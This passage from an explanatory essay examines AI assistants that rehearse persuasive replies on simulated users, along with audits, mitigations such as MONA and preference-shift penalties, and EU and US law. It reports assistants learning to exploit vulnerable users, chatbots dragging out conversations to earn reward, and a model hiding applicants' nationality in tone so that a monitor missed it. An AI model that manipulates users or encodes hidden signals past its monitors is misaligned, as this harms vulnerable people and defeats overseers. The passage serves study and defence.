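One exchange may not be enough to detect these effects either. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026) tested nine chatbots with simulated users who had various mental health vulnerabilities. Risk usually built up over several turns, as supportive replies repeatedly reinforced the user's problem. The riskiest user profiles differed between chatbots.

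Even a clear difference between matched profiles does not prove rehearsal. A stored preference, a stereotype from the training data or a habit learned in training could produce the same difference. The developer can test whether rehearsal is the cause by switching off the simulator while keeping the user's history. If the extra pressure on indebted users disappears, the rehearsal was responsible. An outside auditor would need the developer's cooperation to run this test. Ruth could ask her question again with memory switched off, but a different answer would show only that her history mattered or that the assistant's wording had varied by chance.

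### How many profiles an audit needs

Williams and colleagues' assistant learned to exploit vulnerable users even when they were only 2% of the total, and standard tests did not register it. A small random audit could easily miss such targeting too. If 2% of users are targeted, the probability that *n* randomly chosen profiles include at least one of them is 1 − 0.98ⁿ. For a 95% chance, the auditor needs

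$$n\ge\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.98}\approx 148.3,$$

or 149 profiles. That is only enough to include a targeted user. If the assistant applies pressure in half of its conversations with targeted users, and the auditor tries each profile once, a 95% chance of seeing it happen takes 299 profiles.

One pushy reply among 299 would also prove little, since assistants occasionally write pushy replies to anyone. The average rate would not reveal much either. Suppose the assistant targets 2% of users and pressures 60% of them, compared with 10% of everyone else. The overall rate is then 11%, which an auditor could easily mistake for chance variation around 10%. An auditor sampling at random would need about 2,500 profiles to get 50 targeted users to compare with the rest.

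Audits should therefore oversample people who are likely to be vulnerable, such as those with debts, addictions or few friends. If this raises the share of targeted profiles from 2% to 20%, 14 profiles are enough for a 95% chance of including one. *Safer for Whom?* (2026) concentrates on one such group. It takes real questions from an online forum about eating disorders and sends them either alone or with short biographies that vary the user's vulnerability, body mass index, gender and race.

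Oversampling distorts the overall rate, but the auditor can correct this by weighting each group by its share of users. A more serious problem is that the auditor may guess wrongly about who is vulnerable. In one of Williams and colleagues' experiments, the only clue to a user's gullibility was a liking for red. An audit should therefore also include a random sample of profiles and vary apparently irrelevant details in some of them.

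### Measuring the effect on people

How manipulative a reply looks doesn't always match how much it changes someone's mind. Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Puppet Master*, tested whether software can distinguish appearance from effect. In their study, called PUPPET, 1,035 people in the United States and Britain asked GPT-4o for everyday advice, such as whether to start investing. In some conversations, the model had a hidden aim, which could be harmful (encouraging unnecessary spending) or beneficial (pointing out cheaper options). Some versions also used the participant's personal details. Participants rated their agreement with a related statement from 0 to 100 before and after five to ten rounds of conversation.

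The researchers applied four existing methods for detecting manipulation or persuasion, which gave nine scores per conversation. Only one of these scores, a general rating of persuasiveness, correlated significantly with how far people's beliefs moved, and it did so weakly (0.137). An auditor who scanned transcripts with these methods might find manipulative language but would learn little about its effect.

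Four language models then predicted each participant's final rating from the conversation and the initial rating. The correlation between predicted and actual changes ranged from 0.38 to 0.46. Adding demographic facts and personality scores clearly improved the predictions of only one model. The actual change averaged 3.3 points, but GPT-4o predicted 2.0 and Llama 3.1 predicted 6.1.

These predictions are less useful than the correlations suggest. Individual changes had a standard deviation of about 22 points, so predicting the average change for everyone would give a typical error of about 22. GPT-4o's error, measured the same way, was 20. Some of the correlation may also come from the initial ratings, since someone who starts at 95 can move down much further than up. Such a model could help an auditor decide which conversations to examine first, but it could not replace asking people.

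The largest of these evaluations with people is Google DeepMind's *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026). Like PUPPET, it did not test an assistant that rehearses. Its 10,101 participants in Britain, the United States and India made decisions about public policy, investments or food supplements. One group talked to a version of Gemini 3 Pro that had a hidden goal and instructions to use manipulative tactics. A second group talked to a version that had the hidden goal but, instead of those instructions, was told not to deceive. A third group read one-sided information cards. Participants reported their beliefs and could also give up part of a bonus, for example to donate to a cause or to invest.

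In the policy conversations, 30.3% of the model's replies contained a manipulative tactic when it was instructed to use them, and 8.8% when it was not. The two versions did not differ significantly in how often they changed people's beliefs or behaviour, though both had more effect on beliefs than the cards did. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change, and casting doubt on the participant's surroundings with more. These associations may not be causal, since the model may have tried fear on people who were already resisting. In the investment and supplement tasks, the instructed version did better on some measures. Results differed between countries, especially between India and the other two, so findings from one country or subject may not apply to others.

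When Akbulut and colleagues generated artificial policy conversations, the model used manipulative tactics more often than it did with real people. A developer who relies on simulated users to check an assistant could therefore misjudge how it behaves with real ones, and rehearsal on simulated users can fail for the same reason.

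## How developers and lawmakers could restrict it

In experiments by Williams and colleagues, safety examples and filters did not reliably stop assistants from manipulating vulnerable users, because the training still rewarded manipulation. Developers could instead change the reward or limit what the simulator knows about the user. Lawmakers could prohibit certain uses.

### Scoring a different outcome

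In the subscription example, if the company scored rehearsed replies by how well the user understood them instead of by whether the user paid, the plain list of options would score higher than the discount. If the user has stated a goal, such as cancelling before Friday, the company could score how much each reply helps them reach it.

*CogManip* (2026), a test of manipulation in long conversations, offers some evidence that a model's objectives affect how it manipulates users. The researchers gave DeepSeek-V3.2 extra instructions, such as to steer the user towards one option, prolong the conversation or make the user more dependent. Such goals could shift the model from openly distorting the user's thinking to covert emotional control. Instructions to comply with rules tended to reduce the most harmful manipulation, but milder tactics such as obfuscation became more common under benign guidance.

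A better objective costs the company some sales and is harder to measure, since simulated copies that are far more rational than their users may understand explanations that would confuse the real people. A company could check for this by asking a sample of real users to explain what happens if they cancel.

Small details of the scoring matter too. *Dialogue Model Optimization via Agent Game and Adaptive Tree-based GRPO* (2026) warns that chatbots can earn reward by dragging out conversations with repetitive questions. Its simulated user can therefore end the conversation, and the chatbot's reward depends partly on the predicted probability of this at each turn. That could teach a chatbot not to waste people's time. But a chatbot rewarded only for keeping the user from leaving would again learn to prolong conversations.

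*MADS* (2025), a system that generates persuasive conversations for marketing, limits how often its simulated customers may accept an offer. The limit keeps the conversations from derailing and was not designed to protect anyone. A developer could adapt the idea by discarding drafts that almost every simulated user accepts, but this would also discard good offers.

### Penalising predicted changes in preference

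A recommender system chooses what appears in a feed of videos or news. If a company trains one to maximise engagement over a long period, the system can increase engagement by shifting users' tastes towards those that are easier to satisfy. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), Carroll, Dragan and colleagues proposed predicting such shifts before real users see the system, and penalising them during training.

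Their method learns a user model from records of what users saw and what they chose. The model estimates a user's preferences at each step and predicts how these would develop under a different recommender. The training objective then values each chosen item *x* in three ways:

$$\text{score}=x\cdot u_{\text{now}}+\nu_1\,(x\cdot u_{\text{start}})+\nu_2\,(x\cdot u_{\text{natural}}).$$

The first term uses the user's current preferences and the second uses their original ones. The third uses the preferences they would have developed if the system had recommended items at random, which Carroll and colleagues call natural shifts. The weights $\nu_1$ and $\nu_2$ set the importance of the last two terms.

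Suppose a user has watched conspiracy videos for weeks and now values another one at 0.9. They would have valued it at 0.1 originally and at 0.2 after random recommendations. With equal weights, these values add up to a score of 1.2. A gardening video with values of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.5 scores 1.6, so it ranks higher even though the user would currently enjoy it less.

The researchers tested this on simulated users. "Short-sighted" systems in the table optimise only the next choice, while "far-sighted" ones optimise the whole sequence.

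| Recommender | Current preferences | Original preferences | Natural preferences | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Far-sighted, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Short-sighted, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Far-sighted, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

The penalty reduced the far-sighted system's engagement by 30%, from 7.49 to 5.28. The penalised system's much higher sum is less impressive because the system trained on that sum. The researchers also designed the simulated users to become more predictable if their tastes moved in certain directions, so manipulation was bound to increase engagement. The experiment shows that a penalty can work, but not how often real recommenders change people's tastes or how well the method would handle real users.

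Nobody can observe what a user would have wanted after using a different recommender, so a company using this method has to simulate the user to calculate the penalty. The same simulation would help a company that wanted to change the user's preferences.

The simulation can also make a manipulative system look much less harmful than it is. In one test, the researchers trained the far-sighted systems on the learned user model instead of the true simulated users. The user model then estimated the sum for the unpenalised, manipulative system at 7.17, when it was really 3.36. Its estimate for the penalised system was close, at 15.15 compared with 15.52, and it ranked the two systems correctly.

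An assistant would need a different baseline, because a random reply to a question is useless. A developer could compare the rehearsed reply with the one the assistant would have sent without rehearsal. Estimating the average change across many users, without building a twin of each one, might be enough. The penalty would still discourage some good changes, such as a user dropping a false belief after a clear explanation. Carroll and colleagues accept that their list of safe changes is incomplete and that the method will sometimes penalise harmless systems.

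### Ignoring gains that come from changing the user

In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) try to remove the incentive to manipulate without defining which preferences are good. They call a part of the world, such as a person's political beliefs, "delicate" if it is hard to specify a reward for it and deliberately influencing it could easily do harm.

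In one illustration, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path earns a reward of 1 and the short path earns 10, but someone is standing on the short path, and the agent could push them into a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person and takes the short path. The proposed agent calculates its reward as if the person were still standing there, so pushing gains nothing and it takes the long path. If the person falls in for some other reason, the agent will use the short path.

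In general, the agent chooses

$$a^{*}=\underset{a}{\mathrm{argmax}}\ E\big[U(a,Z_{\bar a})\big].$$

*U* is the reward, and $Z_{\bar a}$ is the state the delicate part would have reached if the agent had taken a default action $\bar a$.

In the subscription example, suppose a reply about everything the user will lose has a predicted renewal rate of 0.62, partly because it makes the user anxious. If the simulation holds anxiety at the level a plain reply would produce, the predicted rate falls to 0.45. The plain reply has a predicted rate of 0.50, so the assistant sends that one.

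This method is hard to apply because a reply affects a decision almost entirely through the user's mind. If the developer treats all beliefs as delicate, the assistant gets no credit for informing the user with a clear explanation. If the developer treats only moods as delicate, the assistant can still get credit for misleading the user with selected true facts, as in the loan example. The developer has to decide which ways of influencing someone are legitimate, so the method cannot settle the philosophical dispute about manipulation.

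Farquhar, Carey and Everitt tested the method in a simulated recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article. Users became more interested in whatever they saw. The method slowed the drift in their preferences with no meaningful loss of accuracy and added less than 15% to the training time. But preferences still drifted, as they did even when the system made random recommendations. Removing the incentive to cause a change is therefore safe only if the change is unlikely to happen by accident. For example, the method wouldn't stop an assistant from making lonely users dependent on it just by being pleasant.

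This method depends on simulation too. The researchers show that, beyond a single step, experiments alone cannot identify the effects the method needs, so they calculate those effects in simulated environments, where they can make the necessary assumptions.

### Limiting optimisation over many turns

Some manipulation takes several messages. An assistant might first make a user feel guilty and only later ask for money. Ordinary reinforcement learning would give the earlier messages credit for the eventual payment. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose a training method that withholds this credit:

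$$\text{ordinary credit}=r_i+r_{i+1}+r_{i+2}+\dots\qquad\text{MONA credit}=r_i+\text{approval}_i.$$

Here $r_i$ is the immediate reward for step *i*, and the approval is an overseer's judgement of how useful the step will be later. If a payment at the fourth message earns a reward of 1, ordinary training can credit all of it to the guilt-inducing first message. Under MONA, the first message earns only the overseer's approval.

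None of the tests involved persuading users, but one involved similar hidden coordination. A language model first rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan using only the rewritten version. The researchers had set up the test so that nationality perfectly predicted the right answer. With ordinary training, the model learned to signal nationality through the tone of the rewritten application. It described the same finances more doubtfully for an English applicant than for a Welsh one, and a monitor that looked for mentions of nationality did not catch this. When the model was trained with MONA instead, changing the applicant's nationality did not affect its decisions.

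Farquhar and colleagues then replaced the overseer's judgement with a simulation. They had a frozen copy of the model continue from each summary and scored the summary by the resulting decision. The model again learned to hide nationality in its summaries. This is a problem for combining MONA with rehearsal, because rehearsal also scores a message by its simulated consequences. To keep MONA's protection, developers would need an overseer to judge whether the message looks reasonable, without using the simulated outcome.

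MONA also cannot prevent manipulation within a single reply, such as flattery. It may reduce performance, because the model will not learn good strategies that the overseer fails to recognise. The researchers do not recommend it for today's systems and suggest trying better monitoring first. They developed it for future models whose strategies people may not understand.

A developer could similarly limit live rehearsal by letting the assistant simulate only the user's next reaction. This would also make the assistant less useful to users. Ling and colleagues' film recommender, for example, found the right title less often when it considered only the immediate benefit of each question.

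### Limiting what the simulator knows

A company could have its assistant rehearse on a simulated general audience instead of a copy of the user. The assistant would probably lose little persuasive power, since personalisation added little in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments. The restriction would therefore do little against tactics that work on almost everyone. It would mainly protect privacy and people with unusual weaknesses. It could also spread harm to more users. Zhang and colleagues' assistant became more flattering to everyone when it could not tell which users wanted validation.

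The company could also let the assistant remember that Ruth is vegetarian but keep its memory out of the planner. It would have to withhold the memory from both the program that writes the drafts and the one that simulates her. If it withheld the memory only from the simulator, the assistant could still write a draft about her debts, and a simulation of an average customer might choose it. The planner would still have the current conversation, and Williams and colleagues' assistant could learn from that alone who was vulnerable.

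Developers or lawmakers could cap the number of drafts an assistant may test. Under the pre-testing formula, the expected gain is proportional to $e_N$, which is 2.75 for 200 drafts, 1.87 for 20 and 1.16 for five. Cutting the number from 200 to 20 would remove only about a third of the gain, and cutting it to five would remove 58%. The cap would weaken helpful rehearsal by the same proportion, and it would not affect an assistant that already learned persuasive habits in training.

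These three limits are proposals, and a developer would need to test whether they reduce manipulation in practice.

### Consent, records and an off switch

Bonagiri and colleagues base their proposal for separate consent on dynamic consent, a practice from medical research in which participants can change their permissions over time. Diego, their hypothetical patient, could allow the clinic to simulate his treatment but forbid it to simulate his family's involvement. The clinic could override these choices only in narrow emergencies and would have to record and justify doing so.

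They also propose a public document for each twin, listing the mental traits the twin is said to model, the evidence for each, and prohibited uses. People could challenge a simulation by saying it does not represent them, without having to prove a technical fault.

The independent review they propose would also cover companies that simulate customers to improve a product. Research on people usually needs ethical approval, but this kind of product work may not count as research. All of this would take time and money, and they have not tested any of it.

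The closest experiment on user control is the TalkTuner dashboard, which let people correct a chatbot's estimates of them. It had no switch to stop the chatbot from predicting their reactions. Such a switch would be simple to build for a separate simulator but much harder for predictions made inside the chatbot's network, where turning off memory would not remove the ability to predict.

Disclosure may not protect people, even if it informs them. *Train Yourself as an LLM* (Fan, Ge and colleagues, 2026) cites studies in which messages stayed persuasive even when labels identified them as AI-generated or possibly biased. A label such as "chosen from 200 drafts to make you renew" might work better because it would reveal much more.

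### Teaching people how models learn to persuade

Fan and colleagues built and tested a defence that does not depend on the company. LLMimic is a tutorial of about 15 minutes in which people play the part of a language model in training. They predict the next word, imitate example answers, and choose the reply that a reward system would score highest. The tutorial also shows how models use emotion and personal details to persuade.

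The trial included 274 American adults. About half used the tutorial, and the others watched a video on the history of AI. Each person then talked with one of three persuasive chatbots. One asked for donations to Save the Children, one tried to get money for no particular cause, and one recommended hotels, prioritizing some as "featured". The chatbots adapted their messages to people's demographics but did not rehearse them.

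The tutorial reduced the odds of being persuaded by 42% (odds ratio 0.58, 95% confidence interval 0.35 to 0.96). The number of people who gave in would fall by less than 42%. If half of an untrained group gave in, the same odds ratio would reduce the share to 37%. The interval allows for a very small effect. The researchers asked people to act as if money would change hands, but none did. They did not test whether the benefit lasts.

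People became harder to persuade in all three scenarios, including the charity appeal. Fan and colleagues also see signs of better judgement, because trained participants rated the hotel chatbot as more truthful and socially responsible. Those ratings could equally be a warning, since the chatbot was promoting certain hotels. Neither people's knowledge of AI nor their trust in it predicted who gave in, so the researchers could not use either to explain the effect.

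The trial gives another reason to distrust simulated targets. OpenAI had reported that a chatbot trying to extract money from another language model succeeded up to 57% of the time, while 32.4% of people in the trial's control group agreed to pay.

### What AI companies' own rules cover

The *Model Spec* (2025) sets out how OpenAI intends its models to behave. Its aim is for models to be "useful, safe, and aligned with the needs of users and developers". Those needs can conflict when a developer builds a sales assistant, and the document uses a "chain of command" to resolve conflicts between its goals. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list an August 2026 update covering topics including suitable relationships between assistants and teenagers.

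Written rules also need testing. OpenAI acknowledged in the 2025 version of its document that its products did not yet fully follow it, and has since released tests to measure how well they do. Anthropic's constitution likewise describes how Claude should behave.

Rules about a model's behaviour may not cover rehearsal. Each of 200 drafts could be honest and polite, while a separate program picks the one most likely to get the user to renew. To cover this, a company would need a rule about how its products choose between acceptable replies.

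Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets a different kind of rule, which applies when a model's abilities become dangerous. It lists harmful manipulation among the ways people could misuse a model, alongside cyberattacks and weapons. The previous version, as quoted in Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025), concerned models that someone could use to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors in identified high stakes contexts". If a model reaches the critical level, the company must protect the model's weights against theft and reduce the risk to a level it considers acceptable before release.

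A rehearsed subscription offer would probably fall far below this level, which requires the potential for large-scale harm. The framework also concentrates on "threat actors" who misuse a model, not on businesses that use one to sell. It is more relevant to mass political persuasion, where rehearsal should be part of the assessment because the company says it tries to test models with the extra software and computing power that others are likely to add. Hackenburg and colleagues showed that such additions can matter when they used a reward model to make a small Llama model about as persuasive as GPT-4o.

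Google DeepMind (2026) called the manipulation threshold "exploratory" when presenting its experiments with people. The 2026 framework introduced lower warning levels for some other risks but not for manipulation. The commentary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* criticises the framework for relying on the company's own judgement with little outside accountability.

### The EU ban on manipulative AI

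The EU's AI Act has prohibited certain manipulative systems since February 2025. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, with lower limits for small firms. A practice must meet every element of Article 5(1)(a) to be prohibited under it. The table applies those elements to the renewal offer that Ruth's assistant rehearsed on a copy of her.

| Element | Ruth's renewal offer |
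|---|---|
| Someone sells, deploys or uses an AI system | Met |
| The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques | Arguable, and stronger if the assistant poses as a neutral adviser |
| The aim or effect is to distort behaviour materially by appreciably impairing the person's ability to make an informed decision | Depends on why the draft worked |
| The person makes a decision they would not otherwise have made | Possible, if she would have cancelled after a plain reply |
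| This causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to | Unlikely for a cheap subscription |

The rehearsal log could help prove the fourth element. If the company's own simulation predicted renewal in 70% of trials with the chosen reply and 30% with plain instructions, the company would find it harder to argue that the wording made no difference, although the prediction could still be wrong about Ruth.

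The harm requirement is probably the biggest obstacle to applying the ban. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines, which do not bind the courts, cover physical, psychological and financial harm. A few unwanted monthly payments would rarely be serious enough, but an unaffordable loan might be, and so might pressure that led someone to stop medical treatment.

Article 5(1)(b) covers systems that exploit a person's vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. It also requires material distortion of behaviour and significant harm, but the system need not use a manipulative or deceptive technique. A payment break aimed at Ruth's suspected debts could exploit her economic situation even if the assistant were open about its purpose. But the Act's preamble gives extreme poverty as an example of such a situation, so being late with some bills may not qualify.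 Loneliness or gullibility would count only if it resulted from one of the listed causes, so the ban would miss some of the people Williams and colleagues' assistant learned to target.

A company cannot escape either ban just by showing that it did not intend harm, because both cover a system's effect as well as its aim. This matters for rehearsal, where a program may select a harmful message without anyone knowing why it works. The preamble also states that lawful advertising is not manipulative in itself, so rehearsal alone would not make an advertisement illegal.

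Bonagiri and colleagues object that the GDPR's rules on decisions apply too late, and that objection also holds here. Many rules for high-risk AI apply to particular areas, such as employment and education, and could miss a political campaign that uses simulated people to find persuasive messages.

### Consumer and chatbot laws

Ordinary consumer law may be more useful against a rehearsed sales pitch. The EU's 2005 directive on unfair commercial practices prohibits misleading and aggressive selling that is likely to change a consumer's decision, including a decision to end a contract, even if it causes no significant harm. A practice is more likely to count as aggressive if the trader knowingly exploits a serious misfortune that impairs the consumer's judgement. A company could argue that it never knew about Ruth's debts, because its program chose the reply without recording a reason. Lawmakers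 could close this gap by making a company responsible for what its simulator exploits, even if no employee knows about it.

Some newer American laws require disclosure. California's law on companion chatbots, signed in 2025, requires operators to tell users that they are talking to an AI if a reasonable person could think otherwise. It excludes bots used only for customer service, so it would not cover an assistant that only handles subscriptions. New York requires many businesses to tell customers when an algorithm set a price using their personal data. Neither law requires a company to disclose that it tested the wording of a message on a simulated customer.

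### The case against a broad ban

A law against simulating users would stop much of the research that reveals manipulation, including Williams and colleagues' experiments and audits with invented profiles. It would also rule out Carroll and colleagues' penalty, because it requires a model of the user.

A ban would also prevent considerate uses. An assistant could no longer check whether an explanation would confuse a beginner, and Diego's clinic could not test whether a message might shame him. Bonagiri and colleagues add that digital twins could help people with memory problems or difficulty communicating, who might be excluded from work or care if they lost access.

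A ban only on simulating named people would still allow most safety tests, since these can use invented users. But it would stop Diego's clinic from simulating him, even if he had asked for it. A narrower rule could forbid companies from rehearsing sales or political persuasion on a simulation of a named person without that person's separate consent, and allow rehearsal for a goal the person has chosen.

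A narrow rule is hard to apply because the same simulator can serve both permitted and banned purposes. Bonagiri and colleagues therefore want regulators to assume that a company could use any twin for harm. A complete ban would avoid arguments about purpose, but inspectors would still have to find the simulator. If an assistant predicts reactions inside its neural network, inspectors may be unable to tell whether it has broken either rule.
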